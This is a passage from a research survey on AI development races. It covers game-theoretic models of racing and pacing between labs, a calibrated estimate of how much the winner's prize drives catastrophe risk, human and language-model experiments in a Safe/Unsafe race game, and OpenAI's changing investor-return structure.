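
upper cutoff = (1 − *g*) × *α*

Suppose a year of progress at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 30 percent and lowers its rival's by 20 percent, and safety advances at half that speed. Each firm's profit then grows by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both pace. If the hazard rate of racing is below 5 percent a year, the extra growth outweighs the danger for the firms, and they cannot sustain pacing from the safety threshold.

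A firm that slows to half speed while its rival keeps racing gives up 15 percentage points of growth. If the hazard rate is above 15 percent, a firm in the lead would slow down even if its rival kept racing, at least for a while, so a race can't last. Between 5 and 15 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. When the hazard rate rises with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant rate that would make a race worth the same to the firms.

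In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. In one of the paper's examples, two level firms would each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit by pacing forever and 0.345 by racing forever. A leader that slowed down until its rival caught up and then raced again would earn only 0.340, because its rival would not slow down. The firms can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

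Pacing may also be impossible if AI is already far ahead of safety research. With the 30 and 20 percent figures, a hazard rate of 10 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent, two equally advanced firms would be willing to pause for up to about three years while safety caught up. If safety needed longer, they would keep racing, because by waiting they would lose growth while the danger continued. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 80 percent of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs would fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent.

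### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how advanced those models are. Fudenberg and Koh add this secrecy to the model by assuming that a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed delay. During the delay, a firm can race while its rival still believes that both are pacing. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing, the cheating firm has a lasting lead.

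When the hazard rate is below the lower cutoff, no equilibrium keeps both firms pacing, however short the delay. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible with any delay. Between the cutoffs, it is possible only if the delay is short enough. At a hazard rate of 6 percent, with the other figures as before, the model's formula implies a maximum delay of about one year. At 10 percent, the maximum is almost six years, because a firm that cheats has more to fear from the race it would start.

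A larger gap between leading and following has the opposite effect. Suppose a year of progress now raises a firm's own profit by 40 percent and lowers its rival's by 30 percent. Progress by both firms together is worth as much as before, but a firm that leads gains more at its rival's expense. The lower cutoff stays at 5 percent, while the upper one rises from 15 to 20 percent, so racing can persist at higher levels of danger. At a hazard rate of 6 percent, the longest delay that allows pacing falls from one year to eight months.

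Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses advanced AI models. In their model, this helps even if the evaluator has no power to stop anyone, because a rival can respond sooner.

### Waiting for a rival's mistakes

A firm may also hold back because it wants another firm to take the first risk. Choi and colleagues modeled this with two firms over two periods. Each firm can deploy its AI immediately or test it privately and decide later. Deployment reveals whether the AI is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after the first period. Each firm is legally liable for part of the harm its AI causes. If both AIs rely on similar technology, one firm can also learn from the other's failure that its own AI may be unsafe.

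A firm that deploys first and turns out to have a safe product keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. Suppose the two AIs are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe AI earns 1 per period for whoever serves the market, an unsafe one costs 1 in liability, and both periods count equally. The firms' formulas then give these results for two levels of risk and testing:

| Risk and quality of private tests | First firm keeps 60% of the market | First firm keeps 90% of the market |
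|---|---|---|
| 55% chance of being unsafe, tests always detect it | Both wait and expect 0.225 each | Both deploy at once and expect 0.175 each |
| 60% chance of being unsafe, tests detect it 70% of the time | Both wait and expect 0.047 each | Both deploy at once and expect 0.10 each |

In the first row, both firms would do better to wait, because the tests will show everything they need to know, but a large first-mover advantage makes them deploy too early. In the second row, the tests are less reliable, and the firms would do better if at least one deployed immediately and both learned from the result. With a small first-mover advantage, each waits for the other to deploy, so neither learns what would happen.

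The second kind of delay hurts the firms but may benefit everyone else. In the second row, society would be better off if both firms waited whenever an unsafe AI would do more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a safe one does good in one period. Choi and colleagues conclude that if the harm would be catastrophic, neither firm should deploy early unless later periods count for much more than the first.

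In the model, as the chance that the AI is unsafe rises, firms go from deploying too early to waiting too long by their own standards. At very high risk, they wait and are right to do so. In one range, firms deploy early only because each expects the other to, although both would be better off waiting.

A firm can learn from a rival's failure only if the firm survives it. Choi and colleagues' results therefore apply more to faulty products and limited accidents than to a catastrophe that would end the industry.

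### Why the models disagree

The models differ most in how a rival reacts when a firm holds back, and in whether holding back makes anyone safer:

| Model | If one firm holds back | Effect on the danger | What a greater danger does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | The rival deploys anyway | None | Nothing, or speeds up deployment if each trusts only itself |
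| *Racing to Ruin* | A rational rival stops once it notices, if the danger is high enough | Ends when both have stopped | Makes firms stop earlier |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The rival may pace or race | Ends when safety catches up | Makes pacing easier to sustain |
| Choi and colleagues | The rival may deploy and reveal whether the AI is safe | Firms can test first or learn from the rival | Eventually makes both wait |

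Much of the disagreement is over how likely a developer thinks its rival is to go ahead regardless. Tan sets this chance at 100 percent. In *Racing to Ruin*, the chance is lower when rivals can promptly observe each other, because a rival that sees a firm stop has a reason to stop too, but distrust raises it again. A laboratory could therefore apply Fudenberg and Koh's model to a competitor it can watch and Tan's to a secretive foreign project. If it believed the foreign project would deploy anyway, an agreement with the competitor would do little to reduce the danger.

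The most worrying possibility for AI may be that stopping leaves much of the danger in place. Companies can stop training stronger models and still run the ones they have, and copies may already have spread. If the existing models are safe enough, a pause ends most of the risk, as in *Racing to Ruin*. If they are dangerous but safety research will catch up, companies have reason to wait for it. But if the danger is permanent, companies may keep training stronger models because they have little left to protect.

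The effect of a larger prize depends on which payoffs grow. If every firm's profits grow tenfold at every level of technology, firms behave the same way in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models. In Tan's model, a larger prize makes deployment attractive sooner unless the cost of deployment also grows. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms weigh profit against liability. A single firm with one chance to deploy and no way to test would accept a risk of up to 50 percent if the profit from a safe AI equaled the liability from an unsafe one. If the profit doubled and the liability stayed the same, it would accept a risk of up to 67 percent.

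A larger prize gap is more consistently harmful. It lengthens the race in *Racing to Ruin*, shortens the longest delay at which pacing still works in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and can lead developers to deploy early instead of testing carefully in Choi and colleagues' model. In Tan's model, a developer weighs the gap against the cost of deploying, so he proposes both sharing the prize and making developers liable for unsafe deployment. If the follower received 45 percent of the prize in the first example, developers would want to lead only once the AGI was worth more than 125, instead of 12.5.

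## A calibrated estimate of how much the prize speeds up AI laboratories

The models so far show when a prize gives developers a reason to hurry, but not how much of their hurry it explains. Gan estimates this for three labs. In the main version, competition for the prize accounts for about two thirds of the extra risk that racing creates. That share falls below half if AGI is less dangerous than Gan assumes, and it depends heavily on a guess about how fast labs would race.

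### Three labs in a takeoff period

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of the three labs divides its chips among research on stronger models, safety research and paying customers. Safety research always gets 5 percent. Each lab chooses a fixed share for research on stronger models for the whole period, and customers get the rest. If all three labs choose 50 percent, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

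Cutting a lab's research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22. This is because doubling the number of chips makes research only about 40 percent faster, and a lab's stock of chips doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

Part of the danger comes from having a powerful model in use, and it grows every month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both parts, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by nearly two thirds. Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also prolongs exposure to the models already in use. At full speed, the second half of the progress in capability takes only the last three months but accounts for three quarters of the danger.

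A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' stakes. Suppose that if no catastrophe happens, each lab keeps $100 billion and the winner gets another $300 billion. The prize is then half of everything the labs have at stake, as Gan assumes.

### When a lab accepts a month's delay

If the labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is $200 billion if no catastrophe happens. Arriving a month later costs a lab about $0.5 billion through discounting, or 0.25 percent of that payoff. It also lowers the lab's odds of winning, which costs another $5 billion, or 2.5 percent, as in the earlier example with a $300 billion gap. The total cost of the delay is 2.75 percent of the expected payoff.

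In return, a month's delay makes a catastrophe less likely. Let *V* be the fall in cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole takeoff period) if all three labs take a month longer. A fall of 1 percent, or 0.01, raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 1 percent of its current value. A lab that waits alone slows one of the three sources of danger, so the cumulative hazard falls by *V*/3. The lab accepts the delay if *V*/3 is at least 2.75 percent, which requires *V* to be at least 8.25 percent.

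For *N* labs and a monthly discount rate of *r*, the condition is

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π* / *N*

where *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake, *Π*/(*Π* + *N* × *B*). Multiplying by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

Gan calls the right-hand side the lab's hurdle. With three labs, it has these parts:

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
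| Discounting | *r* | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (*N* − 1) × *r* | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π* | 7.5 |
| Total, rounded | | 8.3 |

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together. No lab's odds of winning change, and the hazard falls by the full *V*, so the labs gain from a month's delay whenever *V* is above 0.25 percent. The threshold for a racing lab is 33 times as high.

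In Gan's main case, *V* rises with the research share, because labs that go faster leave less time for safety research. Racing labs speed up until *V* reaches 8.3 percent. If all three labs then took one more month, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 25 to about 27 percent, but no lab wants to take the extra month alone.

### How much of the risk comes from the prize

| Case | Share of chips for research on stronger models | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
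|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Prize is 25% of what is at stake | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| Prize is 75% of what is at stake | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule is what would be best for the labs as a group. It ignores everyone else's losses, so even the remaining 6 percent may be far more risk than the public would accept. It also assumes that no developer outside the rule would overtake the three labs during nearly six years of slow progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by only 12 months,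 it would remove 28 percentage points of risk instead of 69.

In the dollar example, a prize share of 25 percent means a prize of $100 billion instead of $300 billion, and a share of 75 percent means $900 billion. Cutting the prize to a third lowers the risk by 26 points, while tripling it adds only 6, because by then the labs already put everything into research except the 5 percent for safety. The share would also fall to 25 percent if the prize stayed at $300 billion but every lab could keep $300 billion instead of $100 billion. The total at stake would double to $1.2 trillion, but the risk would fall to 49 percent.

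The share of the risk due to the prize depends on which cause we remove first. If speed stops affecting who wins, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap to the common rule's 6 percent. If each lab instead first counts the full harm that its own research does to all three labs, it still loses 2.5 percent to the contest for each month of delay, but it no longer needs three times as much benefit to make up for that loss. The hurdle falls to 2.75 percent and the risk to 33 percent. Removing the contest then closes the last 39 percent of the gap. The prize's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

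Neither cause alone would produce much of a race. Labs would put 0.33 percent of their chips into research on stronger models without the contest, and 3.1 percent without the hazard externality. The 91 percent figure includes the entire joint effect of the two causes in the prize's share, so the average is a fairer summary.

The prize also explains less if AGI is less dangerous. When Gan refits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if counted first and 20 percent if counted second, an average of 44 percent. At this lower risk, a month's delay adds much less safety, so discounting and the hazard externality can explain more of the gap.

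Labs also race harder when there are more of them. Two labs would each put 11 percent of their chips into research, for a risk of 53 percent, while four would each go up to the 95 percent limit, for a risk of 81 percent. These figures assume that extra labs do not by themselves make the industry more dangerous at a given pace. If each lab adds its own danger, labs may each race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs. Each of Gan's labs brings its own chips, whereas the firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues share a fixed pool of resources.

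### Restraint, publication and the White House accord

One lab can do little by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the limit under the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. The rivals slow down because each now has nearly an even chance of winning the prize, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. With a smaller prize, they might speed up in response to slight restraint.

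A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the common rule's pace would not hold either. At that pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent a lab needs, so each would gain by breaking its promise. But in Gan's model, the labs choose their pace only once, so they can't respond to a rival's cheating by racing, the threat that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's work.

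Publication works better in the model. If every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models stronger, any progress moves all the labs forward equally, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears. The hazard externality also disappears, because each lab's research now speeds up and endangers the whole industry in the same proportion. Each lab therefore faces the same trade-off as it would under a common rule, and slows to the same pace without anyone limiting its speed.

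Publication would also discourage this research because a company would pay for all the computing itself but share the benefits with its competitors, according to the AI Futures Project. In practice, a lab that published late would keep a head start for a while, and one that kept some research private would again have a reason to hurry. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings too.

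Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It sets no limit on speed, so in the model every lab's hurdle stays at 8.3 percent and the race does not change.

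The audits could still reduce risk if they made labs do more for safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall by 21 points to 54 percent. That is slightly more than one lab could achieve by almost stopping its research. The labs would still race, putting all their remaining chips into research on stronger models, because better safety makes speed less dangerous. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring the risk down to 4 percent. The accord does not require this increase, and the model can't predict whether audits would cause it.

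If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But the labs would speed up, so the risk would end up at 66 percent.

### How much of the answer is built in

Gan calibrated *κ*, the prize's sensitivity to speed, by assuming that racing labs put half their chips into research. At that pace, a month's delay would be worth 8.3 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percent, and Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 percent to the contest. Anything else that makes labs hurry, such as a wish to cure diseases sooner, is therefore counted as an effect of the prize.

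In the lower-risk case, a month's delay is worth only about 1.7 percent, so the same subtraction leaves about 1 percent for the contest, and *κ* falls from 0.075 to about 0.01. A lab one year ahead of two rivals tied with each other would then win the prize about 36 percent of the time instead of 55 percent. This is a problem because there is no obvious reason why customers should care less about who was first just because AGI is safer.

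The assumed research share has some support. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), cites figures from Anthropic showing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of its computing spending. The model gives customers 45 percent, so labs may already devote more than half to research. Changing the assumed share to 25 or 75 percent hardly affects the part of the gap attributed to the contest, which stays at 90 to 92 percent when the contest is counted first. This result is only weakly reassuring, because Gan refits *κ* each time so that the contest again accounts for whatever the other causes don't.

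The 75 percent risk and the 18-month takeoff period come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them only for illustration and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. In the same example, strict risk limits cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how quickly safety research reduces risk. If such a pause left the risk above about 49 percent, no value of *κ* would make labs choose the assumed pace.

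The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, which now looks quite possible. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. If the model's first milestone still lay ahead when they wrote in November 2026, arrival before 2028 would leave less than 14 months for the whole takeoff period. The prize can still do harm when the takeoff period is short. If *κ* stays at 0.075 and the period would last 9 or 12 months at the usual pace, labs race at the 95 percent limit, and removing the contest still closes over 90 percent of the gap.

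A lab's pace depends on how high it believes the risk is, which may be much lower than 75 percent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, though a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than AI development in general. At 10 percent, a month's delay at the assumed pace is worth 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent needed to offset discounting and the hazard externality. A lab with this belief would put more than half its chips into research even if being first brought no advantage. Shrinking the prize would then do little to slow the lab unless it also came to believe the risk was higher.

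## Experiments with people and language models in race games

The labs in Gan's model always choose the pace that gives them the highest payoff, but real people may not. Laboratory experiments can show how people behave when being first earns them money. In 2026, researchers published results from a game about AI development, played first by people and then by language models. Older experiments studied patent races and contests in which people could gamble.

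### A race for £2

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them at random to play rival technology companies. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more points straight away:

| Player's choice | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
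|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the average length is nine. Whoever has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie share them. Only the winner, or each player in a tie, then risks a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

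Suppose Ann and Ben play with a maximum risk of 60 percent. In the first round, Ann chooses Unsafe and Ben chooses Safe, so she earns 2.4 points and moves 1.5 steps, while he earns 0.6 and moves 1. Over the nine rounds of the race, Ann chooses Unsafe six times and Ben three times. She moves 12 steps and he moves 10.5, so she wins the 100 points. Her chance of a setback is 60 percent × 6/9, or 40 percent, and a setback would leave her with nothing. Ben keeps the points from his rounds whether or not she has a setback.

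Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10 percent, but only 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. At the two higher levels, they would do better if both always chose Safe. But a player facing someone who always chooses Safe can win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move, which carries a setback risk of less than 7 percent in a nine-round race at the 60 percent level.

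At the 90 percent level, the best reply to a rival who always chooses Unsafe is to lose on purpose. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on stays half a step behind, faces no draw and averages about 17 points, compared with 7 for always choosing Unsafe. A real developer could not protect itself by coming second if the winner's AI caused a catastrophe.

### Predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis.

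The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at the 60 percent level and 56.4 percent at the 90 percent level. To measure their attitudes to risk, everyone had chosen between a guaranteed 28 points and a series of increasingly risky coin tosses. People who picked the riskier tosses were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

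After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. A simple comparison suggests that the difference is not due to chance alone. But this group played later, and 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. In regressions that account for people's backgrounds and for partners' influence on each other, the effect of the risk level is no longer statistically clear.

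### Copying a rival

The experiment's other findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for these patterns after the fact. Such a search can easily turn up coincidences. Someone who tests 20 unrelated patterns at the usual 5 percent threshold has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. An exploratory result is therefore mainly a hypothesis to test in the next experiment, though stronger results deserve more confidence.

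The strongest pattern is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) for a player who chose Safe in the previous round and is about level with the rival. This multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (*e*^0.607), so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 percent of the time. The link is weaker in another analysis, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play (coefficient 0.282, *p* = 0.057).

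The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players chose Safe in the previous round, each step of lead lowers the chance of an Unsafe choice (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048). Being one step behind instead of level would raise a 50 percent chance to about 57 percent. If the regression omits the player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). If the player chose Unsafe in the previous round and the rival chose Safe, the estimates add up to +0.17 per step of lead, so being further ahead makes the player slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

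Where laggards did take more risk, the payoffs alone could explain it, even if the players had no fear of falling behind. Choosing Unsafe always earns 1.4 points more in the current round, and a player who is sure to lose the race faces no setback, so she gains by choosing it. A player who is sure to win a nine-round race at the 60 percent level also gains 1.4 points, but she raises her risk of losing more than 100 points by almost 7 percentage points.

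### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17 percent of choices by OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent by Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent by GPT-5.4-nano. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time on average.

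The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. The table gives the percentage of Unsafe choices at each level for five of them. It also includes the people, without their first round, and an evolutionary model of the game in which players copy whatever earns most:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0 | 55.8 | 56.4 |
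| Evolutionary model | 99.2 | 98.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72.3 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8 | 70.8 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7 | 49.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp switch in the evolutionary model, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People hardly reacted to the difference between 60 and 90 percent risk, which is a reason not to assume that real developers will behave like the perfectly calculating ones in a model.

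No language model reproduced the variety of human play. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of 760 human and AI players into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two, both starting with a round in which both players are safe. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

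The models played Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often when their instructions described a company's executive as very fond of risk rather than very cautious. People's measured attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. An AI system's behavior in such a race may therefore depend more on what its operator tells it than on the payoffs.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller, older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well have done better.

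Only the two OpenAI models played races with more than two companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. These results don't support a simple rule that more competitors mean more danger, but they don't refute it either, because adding companies also changed the points per round and the length of the instructions.

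In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often in last place (33 percent) than in the lead (20 percent), as the human study would suggest. When instructed to be fond of risk, it instead chose Unsafe less often in last place (50 percent) than in the lead (63 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal is a sorting effect, since a player who often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in front. Sorting also makes the human evidence about position hard to interpret.

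### Winner-take-all payments and gambling

Neither AI experiment varied how the prize was divided, but several older contest experiments did. *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) kept the total prize money at 360 Danish crowns and changed only its division among three contestants. Each contestant's score was partly random. Contestants could pay for effort, which raised their average score, or for spread, which made very high and very low scores more likely. The instructions compared effort to moving a cannon closer to the target and spread to fitting a longer, less stable barrel.

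The 237 participants made these choices on average:

| Prizes for first, second and third place | Effort | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 13.8 | 3.9 |

Winner-take-all produced the most gambling but did not clearly increase effort over the two middle schemes. Effort fell only when the prizes were nearly equal. The prizes added up to the same total in every scheme, so this is direct evidence that the gap between prizes can affect behaviour separately from their size. But the effect was smaller than theory predicted. Fully rational contestants who cared only about their average winnings would have bought a spread of 10 under winner-take-all and none under the other schemes.

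In *Winning ways* (2024), Fang, Ke and colleagues let people design their own range of possible scores on a screen, as long as the average stayed the same. People gambled more when the prizes were more concentrated at the top, and when more contestants competed for the same number of winning places. In the theory behind the experiment, sharing the prize doesn't always reduce gambling. Moving money from the winner to the worst performer can increase it, because finishing last then pays more.

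People sometimes gamble in a contest even when it lowers their chance of winning. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) gave 192 students 100 points each per round, which they could bet in a lottery with a 20 percent chance of paying four times the stake, or ten times in one version. Only the student with the most points at the end of the round won money. The best choice was always to bet nothing. With four contestants, the other three all lose their bets 51 percent of the time, so whoever bets least has at least that chance of winning.

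The average bet was nevertheless 18 points with two contestants and 37 with four. When students could also see the previous winner's final points total, the average bet rose to more than 50. High winning totals led the others to bet more in the next round, even though the winner had only been lucky. If developers learn from rivals in the same way, one developer who succeeds despite being careless could encourage others to be careless, even where caution would work better.

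In all of these contests, contestants who gambled risked only their own results. Fang and colleagues point out that gambling can even be useful when only the best of several designs goes into production, because riskier attempts improve the expected quality of the best one.

### Laggards who give up and laggards who gamble

In the patent-race theory of Fudenberg and colleagues, a competitor that falls far enough behind drops out. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a version in which players pay for no, low or high effort in each period, and learn a little from each other if both invest. People put in the most effort when level, less when ahead and the least when behind. Races that began level also wasted more money. An experiment by Aghion and colleagues, which Kassab and Xie summarise, likewise found that stronger competition made level rivals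 invest more and laggards invest less.

An earlier test was less favourable to the theory. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a race with several stages. Contrary to the model's predictions, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and a widening gap did not leave the leader racing almost alone. Competitors who were level did invest more near the finish, but this may only be because people invested more the further they had got.

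Giving up and taking more risks are compatible because they are different choices. In the patent-race experiments, catching up costs money that the laggard loses if the attempt fails, so spending less makes sense. In the AI race game, nobody can drop out, and Unsafe play costs a laggard nothing. A real AI developer that falls behind faces both choices. It may be unable to afford more chips but still able to save time by skipping safety tests. A larger prize could make this worse by giving the developer a reason to stay in a race it would otherwise have left.

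### An experiment with a shared danger

Both AI experiments kept the prize at 100 points, and setbacks harmed only the player who had them, so the results can't show whether a larger prize leads people to endanger others. Neither experiment included a version without competition, so the more basic claim that rivalry causes unsafe play also remains untested in this game.

A better test would make every Unsafe move, by either player, add to the chance of a disaster that wipes out both players' points and also takes money from a third person who has no part in the race. Unsafe moves would bring speed but no extra points in the round, so that winning was the only selfish reason to make them. Different groups would then play for different prizes:

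| Version | Winner receives | Loser receives | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap, small total | 200 | 100 | The faster player |
| Large gap, large total | 1,100 | 100 | The faster player |
| Small gap, large total | 650 | 550 | The faster player |
| Large gap, random winner | 1,100 | 100 | A coin toss |

If a disaster is worth 0, enmity as defined in *Racing to the precipice* would be 0.5 in the first version, 0.91 in the second and 0.15 in the third. If the theory is right, people should be most reckless in the second version and more careful in the third than in the first, although the third has four times as much money at stake. In the last version, they should have no reason to be unsafe. If people instead become reckless whenever a lot of money is at stake, they would also play less safely in the third version than in the first.

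At the original exchange rate, 1,100 points would be worth £22, so the results could indicate the direction of an effect but little about its size for a company expecting trillions. The experiment would also need larger groups than the human study, which had between 97 and 136 people in each. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between the 10 and 60 percent risk groups, it would need about 135 people per group before allowing for partners' influence on each other, which raises the number.

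## What AI developers stand to gain and how they have behaved

Players in the laboratory games knew how many points the winner would get. AI developers have no such guarantee, because no law or contract gives the first company to build AGI a portion of the world's wealth. Its owners would hold shares like those in any other company, and AGI would make them rich only if the company earned a great deal from it and the courts kept protecting their property.

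### What a share in an AI company promises

A share is a claim on part of whatever a company has left after paying its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. The claim has no upper limit and no expiry date. If AGI came to do most of the world's work and one company owned it, that company's shareholders could receive a large part of the world's income under the same rules that apply to any other company. This would continue only if those rules lasted, and a government could tax the profits heavily, break the company up or take it over. If the chance of losing the claim were 2 percent a year, the claim would have only a 13 percent chance of surviving for a century.

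OpenAI used to limit what its investors could earn. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 it set up a company that could take outside money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. An investor who paid $10 million for 1 percent of the company would reach the $1 billion limit once the company was worth $100 billion. If the company's value then rose to $10 trillion, the stake would be worth $100 billion without the cap, but the investor would still get only $1 billion.

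In May 2019, TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had defended the cap on investors' returns. He said that with AGI, OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that people could ever reach, and that no single group of investors should own that. His plan for earning investors a return was to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to do so. The company also advised investors to think of their money as a donation, since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

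OpenAI gave up the cap in 2025. In a letter that May, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. If he was right, the race had become less winner-take-all. Investors also wanted the change. That spring, OpenAI had agreed to a $40 billion funding round with SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This suggests investors hoped to earn more than the cap allowed, though a simpler structure also makes it easier to sell shares to the public.

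Since October 2025, OpenAI's owners have held ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, started with about 26 percent, Microsoft with about 27 percent, and staff and other investors with 47 percent, though later share sales change these figures. The foundation appoints the company's board, and it will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17 percent a year. If OpenAI became enormously successful, most of the gains would now go to private owners, whereas under the old terms nearly all of them would have gone to the nonprofit.

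The new terms also protect what Microsoft stands to gain from AGI. Its old agreement excluded AGI, so OpenAI's board could have cut off Microsoft's access to new technology by declaring that AGI had arrived. Microsoft's rights now run until 2032 and include models that OpenAI builds after AGI.

None of the other leading American developers caps its owners' gains:

| Developer | What owners hold | What limits or dilutes their stake in AGI |
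|---|---|---|
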